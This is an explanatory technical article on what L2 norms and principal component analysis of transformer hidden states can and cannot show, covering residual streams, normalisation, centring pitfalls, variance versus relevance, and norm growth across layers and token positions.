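# Norms and principal components of transformer hidden states: what they measure and when they mislead

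## Hidden states, norms and principal components

A transformer language model represents each token of its input (a word or a fragment of a word) as a vector of numbers. Each layer revises this vector, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer; many papers call it an activation vector. Hidden states have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, too many to inspect by eye, so researchers summarise them before plotting them. Two summaries are especially common. The L2 norm is the length of the vector, a single number. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a collection of vectors varies most, and gives each vector a coordinate along each direction.

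Neither tool is new. PCA dates from the early twentieth century, and researchers used it on neural networks before the transformer existed. In 1991, Elman applied it to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models.

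### The residual stream

A token's first vector is its embedding, an entry in a table that the model learns during training. Each layer after that contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a new vector of the same size and adds it to what is already there. If $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $k$, then the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

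$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In their account, a block reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by addition, and the stream itself does no processing. They also say the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. On that view, the individual entries of a hidden state have no special meaning, which is one reason to look at lengths and at directions found from data. A rotation preserves the length of a vector and rotates the principal components along with the vectors.

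A residual stream can be additive without being linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on John Hewitt's page at Columbia University, explains the difference. Adding a vector $v$ to the hidden state at layer 10 does not simply add $v$ to the hidden state at layer 20, because every block in between receives a different input and, because of its nonlinear steps, produces a different output. Likewise, the gap between any two hidden states at layer 20 is their gap at layer 10 plus the difference in what the layers in between added, which can enlarge the gap, shrink it or change its direction.

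### Length and normalisation

The sum above leaves out one operation. The first transformers rescaled the vector after each block. Most later models, GPT-2 and LLaMa among them, use a pre-norm design, in which each block works on a rescaled copy of the hidden state while the stream itself carries on at its original length. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) writes the two halves of such a layer in essentially this form:

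$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h')).$$

The model normalises the hidden state one last time after the final layer, just before the unembedding matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

Norm here stands for a normalisation layer, and the word is unfortunately close to the L2 norm, which is a measurement. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries, the L2 norm is

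$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}.$$

Two kinds of normalisation layer are in common use. LayerNorm, the older, subtracts the average $\mu$ of the vector's own entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\odot g + b, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

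The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm as a substitute for LayerNorm that requires less computation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives Llama 2 as an example of a model that adopted it.

The root mean square is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so RMSNorm, before the gain, gives every vector the length $\sqrt{d}$. For example, the squares of the entries in (2, 4, 4, 8) add up to 100, so its L2 norm is 10 and its root mean square is 5. RMSNorm turns it into (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.6), which has length 2, the square root of 4. Doubling every entry of the original vector raises the L2 norm to 20 and the root mean square to 10, but the output stays the same. LayerNorm's output is also unchanged by doubling. These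 calculations omit the small constant that implementations of both add to avoid division by zero.

A block in a pre-norm model therefore does not directly receive the length of the hidden state it reads, which limits what the norm alone can determine. The measured norm also depends on where a researcher records the vector. It can take any value in the residual stream, but just after a normalisation layer it is nearly constant apart from the effect of the gain and bias.

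Many accounts of the residual stream leave normalisation out of the equations. Elhage and colleagues do so, arguing that one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. This simplification is reasonable for studying which directions a block reads, but less so for studying norms, because the variable scaling is the division by the length of the hidden state (after centring, in the case of LayerNorm).

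### Principal component analysis

PCA requires a collection of vectors, and its output depends on which vectors are included. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which applies to hidden states as follows.

1. Collect $n$ hidden states and stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. They might come from the last token of each of 500 prompts at one layer, or from every token of a book at all layers together.
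2. Compute the mean vector $\bar{x}$ and subtract it from every row. This step is called centring. It differs from the subtraction inside LayerNorm, which removes the average over the entries of a single vector; PCA removes the average over many vectors, separately for each entry.
3. Form the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\bar{X}^\top\bar{X}$, where $\bar{X}$ is the centred data, and find its eigenvectors. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is PC1, the direction of greatest variance. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and so on.
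4. Project. The coordinate of a centred hidden state on a component is its dot product with that component. Two such coordinates place each hidden state as a point on a flat plot.
5. Report the explained variance. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is that component's share of the total.

Because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, a few very long vectors can pull PC1 towards their direction. Vectors with massive activations, which are entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones, can have this effect. Researchers sometimes scale every vector to unit length first, which discards the norm and keeps the direction. They may also fit the components on one set of hidden states and project another set onto them, so that the axes stay the same across conditions. The sign of a component is arbitrary,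 so a plot and its mirror image carry the same information.

Most software applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to the centred data instead of computing the covariance matrix, which takes up 18.6 gigabytes when the vectors have 50,000 entries. Both methods give the same directions. But covariance functions usually subtract the mean automatically, while SVD functions leave that step to the user. Kim and You wrote their paper because people often forget it.

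For example, the four vectors (10, 2), (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, −2) have mean (10, 0). After centring, all the variation lies along the second axis, so PC1 is that axis and explains 100% of the variance. Without centring, the leading direction is the first axis, which accounts for 400 of the 410 units of summed squared length, or about 98%. This direction does not distinguish the vectors, because they all have the coordinate 10 along it. The 98% is a share of summed squared length, which a reader could mistake for explained variance.

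Kim and You work out when the leading uncentred direction is close to the direction of the mean. Divided by the number of vectors, their condition compares the squared length of the mean with the gap between the largest and smallest variance in the centred data. If the squared length is at least about 5.3 times the gap, the cosine between the leading direction and the mean is at least 0.9 in absolute value. When the mean is shorter, the leading uncentred direction may be a mixture of the mean and the true PC1.

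Leaving the mean in can also be a deliberate choice. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, run PCA without centring so that the origin of the plot stays at the zero vector. Distance from the origin then reflects the part of a hidden state's length that lies in the plotted plane, whereas on a centred plot it reflects distance from the average hidden state. The two plots can look alike, so the caption needs to specify whether the data were centred.

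### Three kinds of plot

The simplest plot shows the norm against either layer or token position, usually after some averaging. Ning and colleagues, for instance, ran GPT-2 Large on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each and plotted the norm at each position, averaged over passages and a range of middle layers. One could instead average over tokens and draw one curve per model or per type of prompt.

A two-dimensional scatter plot shows each hidden state as a point, normally with PC1 and PC2 as the axes. Researchers colour the points by something they already know about the inputs, such as the layer, the position, the topic or whether a statement is true. PCA does not use these labels, so any grouping by colour comes from the arrangement of the vectors. If PC1 and PC2 together explain 30% of the variance, the other 70% lies along directions the plot does not show, and two points that coincide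 on the plot may be far apart in the full space.

The last kind starts from activation differences, $\delta = h_A - h_B$, where A and B are two inputs, two conditions or two models. A common method is to average the hidden states for each of two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues did this with the final-token hidden states of prompts where an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, then projected new hidden states onto the difference between the two averages. To compare two models, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version, the researcher subtracts their hidden states token by token on the same text, which requires hidden states of the same size. The researcher can then plot the length of $\delta$ at each layer, or apply PCA to a set of differences.

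Centring needs particular care in that last case because it removes the mean difference, which is the shift the pairs have in common. Centred PCA of the differences therefore shows only how they vary from pair to pair. If every pair differed by the same vector, centring would leave only zeros.

All three plots are appealing because a researcher who can run the model and save its hidden states needs no labelled data or further training to draw them. Computing a norm takes one line of code. Ning and colleagues describe PCA as computationally efficient and free of settings to tune, in contrast to UMAP, a nonlinear method whose plots depend on choices such as the number of neighbours. They also note that PCA captures only linear structure and assumes that variance corresponds to something meaningful.

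### Decodable and used content

Researchers draw these plots to learn what a model represents, but "represents" can mean two things. Content is decodable if a separate classifier can recover it from the hidden state, and it is used if it affects what the model does next. Content can be decodable without being used, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. For example, a model might keep the language of a quoted phrase in its hidden states long after its output has stopped depending on it.

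A plot of hidden states can show that a property is decodable, but not whether the model uses it, because the plot contains no information about what later layers do. If two groups of hidden states form well-separated clusters on a scatter plot of PC1 and PC2, a straight line can divide them, so the property that distinguishes the groups is decodable, at least for those inputs. If the groups also differ in prompt length, that may be the property the clusters reflect. Overlapping clusters are even less conclusive, since the groups may separate along a direction that the plot omits. A gap between two norm curves shows that a classifier could use the norms to help distinguish the groups, but not whether the model responds to the difference.

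Other methods address these claims more directly, and researchers often set them beside a norm or PCA plot.

A linear probe predicts a property of the input, such as part of speech or sentiment, from a hidden state $h$. It is a classifier or regression of the form $\hat{y} = Wh + b$, trained on labelled hidden states. High accuracy on new examples is evidence that the property is decodable, although a probe can also succeed by using a correlated feature such as word frequency.

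A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary. The dictionary usually holds several times more directions than the hidden state has entries. Training uses no labels, and researchers interpret a feature afterwards by examining the texts on which it is most active.

Ablation removes a component of a hidden state, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and measures how the model's output changes. A change is evidence that the model used the component. If the output stays the same, the model may still have relied on another copy of the same information.

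## What a norm or a projection can determine in principle

Some limits on what norms and projections can show follow from algebra alone, so they hold for every model. Suppose, for example, that hidden states have three entries, (x, y, c), which vary independently across inputs. Entry x has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, y has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and c is a label equal to +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the rest. The label might mark whether a statement is true, while x and y depend on other things about the text, such as its topic.

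### Sums of features

Researchers often treat a hidden state as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. If $f_i$ is a feature's direction, a vector of length 1, and $a_i$ is its strength, then $h = \sum_i a_i f_i$ and

$$\|h\|_2^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j).$$

The second sum runs over all pairs of features. It is zero for every choice of strengths only if the features are at right angles to one another, and then the squared norm equals the sum of the squared strengths. In the example, the features are the three axes, so the squared norm is $x^2 + y^2 + c^2$. Because $c^2$ is always 1 and $c$ is independent of $x$ and $y$, the norm contains no information about the label. A probe that reads the third entry gets the label right every time.

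Even when the features are at right angles, a change in the norm does not show which of them grew. The state (50, 0, 1) has a norm of about 50. The norm increases to about 51 if x alone rises from 50 to 51 or if y alone rises from 0 to 10.

When features overlap, strengthening one can shorten the vector. For example, adding a feature with direction (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 10 to the earlier vector (50, 0, 1) gives (44, 8, 1). The norm falls from about 50 to about 44.7 because the new direction partly opposes x.

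An SAE's dictionary usually holds more than $d$ directions, but a space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles, so some of them overlap. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an approximation, as a step towards a theorem that links the norm to features active during reasoning. It assumes that the SAE's directions are nearly at right angles and that the SAE reconstructs the hidden state with little error. The squared norm then differs from the sum of squared feature strengths by a bounded amount, which grows with the reconstruction error and with the overlap between directions. The paper reports that its checks on several models support the assumptions well enough for this purpose.

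The approximation's accuracy depends on how many features are active at once, since small overlaps add up. If 51 features have equal strength and every pair has a cosine of 0.02, the second sum in the formula is as large as the first, and the squared norm is double the sum of squared strengths. Overlaps of mixed sign would largely cancel. The cosines between features that tend to be active together therefore matter more than the average cosine between dictionary directions, although a near-zero average is reassuring.

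### Differences and averages

The length of an activation difference depends on the two norms and on the angle $\theta$ between the states:

$$\|h_A - h_B\|_2^2 = \|h_A\|_2^2 + \|h_B\|_2^2 - 2\,\|h_A\|_2\,\|h_B\|_2\cos\theta.$$

Two states with the same norm $r$ can be any distance from 0 to $2r$ apart. In the example, (48, 14, 1) and (48, −14, 1) are 28 apart but have the same norm, about 50, so a plot of norms would not distinguish them.

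The distance between two hidden states is at least the difference between their norms, because a vector cannot become 5 units longer without moving at least 5 units. So if two curves of mean norm are 5 units apart at some layer, the paired hidden states at that layer are at least 5 units apart on average. If the curves coincide, the states may be identical or very far apart.

Averaging loses information of another sort. A researcher can compute the norm of each hidden state and then average, or average the hidden states and then compute the norm of the result. The two procedures give different answers, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, use a standard identity to describe the gap. For a set of hidden states with mean $\bar h$,

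$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|_2^2}_{\text{mean squared norm}} = \underbrace{\|\bar h\|_2^2}_{\text{squared norm of the mean}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}_{\text{total variance}}.$$

In the three-entry example, the mean state is (50, 0, 0), with a squared norm of 2,500. The total variance is 100 + 25 + 1 = 126, so the mean squared norm is 2,626. The norm of the mean state does not include this variance.

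The omission can be much larger in trained models. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira collected hidden states for the tokens in 739,106 sentences from a corpus of books, using two sizes each of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers trained to fill in missing words. In the sixth layer of the smaller BERT, the words "once" and "winked" have nearly equal mean squared norms, 494.1 and 485.6, but their averaged vectors have squared norms of 239.9 and 404.5. Variance accounts for the remaining 254.2 for "once", over half of its total, and 81.1 for "winked". A plot of averaged norms would show almost no difference between the two words, while a plot of the norms of averages would show "winked" about 30% longer.

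In the middle layers of all six models, the mean squared norm varied little from token to token, so tokens with short average vectors had widely spread hidden states. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira interpret the norm of the average as the strength of a token's meaning, and note that "once" is a function word with little content. But when the mean squared norm is nearly fixed, a short average is equivalent to a wide spread, so the hidden states for "once" might each be as rich in content as those for "winked" but point in more varied directions.

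The total variance is also the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Grouping the example's states by label gives 125 units of variance within groups and 1 between them. The label therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variance, even though it can be decoded perfectly from the states.

Averaging can also isolate the direction a researcher is looking for. Suppose that each pair consists of one state with label +1 and one with label −1, with x and y drawn independently for each state. The squared length of a pair's difference averages 254, of which x contributes 200, y contributes 50 and the label only 4. Given enough pairs, the average difference is close to (0, 0, 2), which points along the label axis. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's can therefore reveal a direction that is hard to see in individual differences. However, the mean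 difference has a length of about 2, while a typical difference between paired states is about 16 units long, so the two lengths should not share an axis on a plot unless each is clearly identified.

### Where length matters

Doubling a hidden state leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, and Zhang and Sennrich show that the same holds for any positive factor $\alpha$, because it cancels:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha h) = \frac{\alpha h}{\alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \odot g = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h).$$

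Adding the same constant to every entry of a hidden state does not change LayerNorm's output, because LayerNorm subtracts the average entry, but it generally does change RMSNorm's. In a LayerNorm model, part of a hidden state's measured length may therefore come from a component that LayerNorm removes before any block receives it.

The table below shows three changes to the state (50, 0, 1), each made separately, with RMSNorm's gain set to 1. RMSNorm gives every vector in this space a length of about 1.73.

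| Change | Distance moved | Change in norm | Distance moved after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 50 to 60 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.006 |
| y from 0 to 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.341 |
| c from +1 to −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.069 |

Of the three changes, moving x has by far the largest effect on the norm but the smallest effect on what the next block receives. Flipping the label doesn't change the norm at all, but it changes the normalised state about twelve times as much as moving x does. A plot of norms would show the three changes in nearly the reverse of their order after normalisation.

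Normalisation cancels growth in the hidden state only when all entries grow by the same factor. If just one grows, the vector turns towards it, and normalisation shrinks the others. When x goes from 50 to 60, the label's normalised entry falls by about a sixth, from 0.035 to 0.029. At x = 5,000 it would be 0.0003. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) argues that a block's output depends on the direction of the hidden state far more than on its scale, so a single entry can grow very large without much altering what the next block computes. The first claim follows from the algebra, but the second doesn't follow from it alone, because growth in a single entry also changes the direction. A model could compensate through the learned gain, which multiplies each entry separately, but whether it does would have to be tested.

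A common rescaling also has consequences further along the residual stream. Let $F$ stand for everything a block adds, which depends only on the normalised state. If a researcher multiplies the hidden state by $\alpha$ and leaves the block alone, the new state is

$$\alpha h + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)) = \alpha\left(h + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\right).$$

The next normalisation layer cancels the outer $\alpha$, but not the one inside the bracket. Doubling the hidden state therefore halves the relative size of what the block adds. If a block adds 5 to y, it turns the state (50, 0, 1) by about 5.7 degrees, but (100, 0, 2) by only about 2.9 degrees. Long hidden states are harder for later layers to redirect, and this effect can accumulate over many layers. Knowing the size of the blocks' outputs at the same layers helps in interpreting a rising norm curve. If the outputs grow in proportion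 to the norm, each layer still turns the hidden state as much as before.

The length of a hidden state also affects training, which adjusts a model's weights using gradients, measures of how the error would change with each number in the network. McClendon and colleagues explain that a gradient passing backwards through a normalisation layer is divided by the root mean square of the hidden state, so a longer hidden state passes back a smaller gradient. They tested this by removing large entries one at a time from the hidden state of the token that acts as an attention sink. The gradient's length multiplied by the root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, which fits the prediction. However, the test covers a narrow range, because removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

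The last exception is the small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) writes it inside the square root:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Its code sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.000001 by default. Scale invariance fails when the mean square of the entries is not much larger than $\varepsilon$. If the two are equal, which requires entries of around 0.001 in size, the normalised vector is about 29% shorter than it would be without $\varepsilon$. The constant is therefore negligible for the example and matters mainly for hidden states very close to zero.

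### Variance and relevance

The coordinates in the example are independent, so its principal components are the three axes in order of variance. PC1 is x, with 100 of the 126 units of variance, and PC2 is y, with 25. Together they explain 125/126, or about 99.2%. PC3 is the label, with the remaining unit. On a plot of PC1 against PC2 coloured by label, the two classes would be evenly mixed.

The 99.2% figure measures how well the first two components reconstruct the hidden states. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains that these components give the best possible two-dimensional approximation to the data, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Someone who had only the PC1 and PC2 coordinates could rebuild the example's hidden states with an average squared error of 1, against a total variance of 126, but would still have to guess every label.

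The calculation doesn't use the meaning of a direction or its effect on the output, but the leading components are sometimes meaningful anyway. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, where PC1 corresponds to overall size and PC2 to an aspect of shape. Together these components explain over 95% of the variance, and a plot of them separates a compact cluster, thought to be one species, from a looser group of related animals. PCA worked well here because the measurements varied most in the ways the animals differed.

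Statisticians have long known of cases where this fails. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, objected to a growing habit of discarding low-variance components before using the rest for prediction. In one of his examples, the height of the cloud base at an airport depends on humidity, which is related to the difference between the air temperature and the dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures usually rise and fall together, so their sum varies much more than their difference. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last component was roughly this difference. It explained only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

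Research on language models has also found that variance is a poor guide to what information can be decoded from hidden states and to what information the model uses. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) defines the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, and notes that PCA measures only the variance. After the third block of GPT-2, two of 768 dimensions account for 90% of the variance. In a Mistral model, the 128 directions of greatest variance overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions that best tracked the output of a much later block.

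The same paper reports that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, is about equal across GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and concludes that importance must be spread broadly. This does not follow from the paper's formula, which multiplies variance by sensitivity. Because variance is concentrated, uniform sensitivity would make importance concentrated too. Importance could be spread broadly if the model were less sensitive to its high-variance directions, as *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports. Changes along GPT-2's eight highest-variance directions moved the output about a fifth as much as changes along random ones.

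PCA also requires its components to be at right angles, but the features a model uses may overlap. If two overlapping features both vary, PC1 will often be a mixture of them, and PC2 will be at right angles to that mixture. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason PCA did worse than most other methods in recent benchmarks on detecting concepts and steering models. They add that PCA beat SAEs in some tests of locating where a model holds information, though simple methods trained on labels generally did better than PCA.

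### Distances on the plot

A plot of the first two components is a shadow of the full space, and a shadow cannot be longer than the distance it represents. By Pythagoras's theorem,

$$\|h_A - h_B\|_2^2 = \underbrace{d_{\text{plot}}^2}_{\text{along PC1 and PC2}} + \underbrace{d_{\text{rest}}^2}_{\text{along all other components}}.$$

The second term is never negative, so two points are at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the plot. Points that overlap on the plot may still be far apart, because $d_{\text{rest}}$ can take any value. In the example, (50, 0, 1) and (50, 0, −1) fall on the same point of the plot.

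The small gap between the two labels, 2 units against a standard deviation of 10 for x, does not make the label harder to read with a linear probe. A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the groups are along its chosen direction relative to the spread within each group along that direction, and here neither group has any spread along c. If random noise with a standard deviation of 2 were added to the third entry, the gap would stay the same but a probe would make many mistakes.

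The distance rule assumes that the plot keeps the original units. It fails after whitening, which divides each component's coordinates by their standard deviation and can stretch small distances. Stretching one axis to fill the page can also make a minor difference look like the main one, although the underlying numbers stay the same.

### Outliers, scale and the choice of inputs

A few very long vectors can change PC1 drastically. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, warn that a single badly corrupted entry in a data matrix can make the result arbitrarily inaccurate. Suppose one of 1,000 states sampled from the example has a third entry of 1,000. The variance along c rises from 1 to about 1,000, and PC1 moves to the third axis, where it explains about 89% of the total variance. The coordinate on PC1 now reveals the label, but on a plot with an axis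 long enough to include the outlier, +1 and −1 look like a single point.

Candès and colleagues propose a remedy that splits the matrix into a part with few underlying dimensions and a part with scattered large entries. They prove that the method recovers both parts exactly under certain conditions, including that the large entries fall at random positions. Massive activations fit this condition poorly because they recur in the same few coordinates. They are also real outputs of the model, unlike the measurement errors the method was designed to remove, so a researcher who filters them out should say so.

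Rescaling the vectors can change PCA results just as much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports measurements on 65,705 hidden states from Pythia-160M, a small language model. PC1 explained 64.01% of the variance at the last layer before the final normalisation and 5.97% after it. A high share of explained variance at one point in the network can therefore fall sharply at the next step, even though that step uses no new information about the text.

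A simple way to check whether PC1 mostly measures length is to correlate it with the norm, then repeat PCA on vectors scaled to unit length. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) does this for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. The check works well on the three-entry example, where PC1 has a correlation above 0.99 with the norm. Scaling every state to unit length removes most of the variation in x. If x and y roughly follow bell curves, the new PC1 is y, with about 95% of the variance, and the new PC2 is the label, with about 4%. A plot that showed no trace of the label before scaling now shows two separate bands. But if the two classes differed only in the length of their hidden states, scaling would erase the difference.

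The choice of inputs has a similar effect. If x were the same for every prompt, the label would move up to PC2 without any rescaling, and if y were constant as well, the label would be PC1 and explain all of the variance. Reducing the share of positive labels from half to 10% would also lower the variance along c from 1 to 0.36, even though the model and the distance between the classes would be unchanged.

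*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows how wide this range can be in practice. For nine tasks, it measured the share of variance at layer 25 that lay along the direction a linear probe uses to distinguish true from false. The share ranged from 0.49% to 29.30% and was below 4% in six tasks. In two tasks, the truth direction had more variance than any direction orthogonal to it, so PC1 must at least partly align with it. In the task with 0.49%, another direction had 28.17%, and a plot of the first two components could easily show no sign of the distinction between true and false.

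## What the norm of a hidden state varies with

In trained models, some of the largest changes in a hidden state's norm come from how many layers have processed the token and where the token is in the sequence. These changes have little to do with what the text means. There is also evidence that norms carry information about content, but interpreting it requires accounting for the effects of layer and position.

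### Depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of a typical hidden state grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, an almost fivefold increase overall. Most other models also have long stretches of roughly exponential growth, though the rate differs. The norm grows faster than exponentially in the smallest versions of GPT-2, and it falls across some layers in some other models.

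One proposed explanation for norm growth is that LayerNorm makes old information easier to outweigh than to delete. Suppose an early block has added a vector $v$ to the residual stream that interferes with a later block's computation. To delete $v$, the later block must add $-v$ at the right length. But its input is a normalised copy of the hidden state, which doesn't directly give the length of $v$, and if the vector it adds is 20% too short, a fifth of $v$ remains. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger size, so that the old information becomes a smaller share of the total. At 4.5% growth per layer, a vector that later blocks don't change has half its original share of the norm after about 16 layers. This explanation is still a conjecture, and the models whose norms fall suggest that blocks can sometimes predict the scale well enough to cancel earlier vectors.

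At least part of the norm growth in GPT-2 XL comes from the weights. When its MLP blocks are given random vectors, all normalised to the same length, their outputs grow from layer 30 to layer 43 at about the same rate as the real outputs, though they are much longer. The random vectors don't come from any text, so this part of the growth can't depend on what a prompt is about.

The growth rate also doesn't determine how much each layer changes the hidden state. If a layer's addition points the same way as the existing state, 4.5% growth requires an addition only 4.5% as long as the state, and the direction does not change. If the addition is at right angles, the same growth requires one about 30% as long, which turns the state by about 17 degrees. GPT-2 XL is between these cases. If its blocks' additions were the same size but at right angles to the state, the norm would grow much less than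 it does, so they must point partly in the state's existing direction.

Extra processing can increase a hidden state's norm even without new text. In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, which links norms to reasoning, Zhang and colleagues ran hidden states through layer 25 of Qwen3-1.7B repeatedly. The norm rose quickly with each pass, and they estimate that a fourth pass would probably take it above the largest value they had otherwise seen in the model.

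There is a more basic problem with comparing norms across layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that one can rescale the residual stream by a different positive factor $a_\ell$ at every layer without changing the function the network computes. Write $F_\ell$ for what block $\ell$ adds, and $\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell$ for the rescaled stream. Then

$$\tilde h_\ell = \frac{a_\ell}{a_{\ell-1}}\Big(\tilde h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell-1}F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde h_{\ell-1}))\Big) = a_\ell\Big(h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1}))\Big) = a_\ell h_\ell.$$

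The second step works because normalisation removes the factor $a_{\ell-1}$. Choosing factors that shrink by the right amount at each layer turns GPT-2 XL into a network that predicts exactly the same tokens but has a flat norm curve instead of one that rises fivefold.

The rescaled network isn't an ordinary pre-norm transformer, because it needs an extra multiplication on the skip connection around each block. The paper acknowledges this and claims only that the two networks compute the same function. Even so, this equivalence shows that a rising norm curve does not on its own mean that later layers do more or represent more. Comparing the norms of two hidden states at the same layer is safer, because the rescaling multiplies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

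### Position and word

The first token of a sequence often breaks the pattern. In GPT-2 XL, its norm grows enormously in the first few layers and then follows a different course from the norms of other tokens. Each token in this kind of model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. If the sequence opens with a standard start marker, the hidden state at that position is the same for every text. Its scale is therefore fixed in advance, which may be why the usual difficulty with cancelling old information does not apply there. Attention sinks and massive activations are also common at the first token.

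A single token with a very large norm can distort an average. Suppose the first token has a norm of 3,000 and every other token a norm of 100. The mean norm is 390 for a prompt of 10 tokens and 129 for a prompt of 100. A plot comparing the two prompts would show a threefold gap, even though they differ only in how many tokens of norm 100 they contain. Leaving out the first token, or using the median, removes the problem.

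The effect of the word itself is harder to determine, partly because it depends on what one averages. As Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's figures for "once" showed, a common word's average vector may be short even when its individual hidden states are not.

Word frequency also complicates some of the evidence in *The Tell-Tale Norm*. Zhang and colleagues made word clouds of the tokens with the highest norms in Qwen3-8B. At layer 20 the prominent words included "can", "may" and "should". By layer 30 they were mostly "if", "then", "so", "but", "and", "or" and "not", which Zhang and colleagues interpret as words that control the course of an argument. These are also among the most common words in English. The size of a word in the cloud reflects its total score, so a word that appears ten times as often will look ten times as important at the same norm. It would be more informative to compare the average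 norms of words with similar frequency.

The same exercise on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave different results. At layer 75 the high-norm tokens were mainly mathematical symbols and fragments of formatting, and connectives became prominent only by layer 79. So which kinds of token have high norms varies with the layer and the model.

### The thin-shell claim

Norms may vary little within a layer. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, claims that hidden states occupy a thin shell, pointing in many directions but having nearly the same length. The idea comes from probability theory. If a vector has $d$ entries drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, its norm is close to $\sqrt d$ and has a standard deviation of about 0.71, however large $d$ is. With 4,096 entries, the norm is about 64 and its standard deviation is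 1.1% of that, and with 8,192 entries the percentage falls to 0.8%.

Guda's study uses eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. It compares hidden states across three sets of prompts, described in Guda's post on the work: 224 short questions with one-token answers, 96 stories to continue, and 84 prompts covering code, mathematics and several languages. Guda reports that hidden states lie in a thin shell across the models tested, and infers that the differences a model needs to represent must lie mainly in direction.

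The measurement is more convincing than the theory behind it, because the entries of a hidden state are not independent and a few directions often hold much of the variance, which widens the spread of norms. Guda acknowledges that the variance is concentrated but argues that normalisation at every layer constrains the norm of the residual stream. The growth of the norm in GPT-2 XL shows that this isn't true of pre-norm models.

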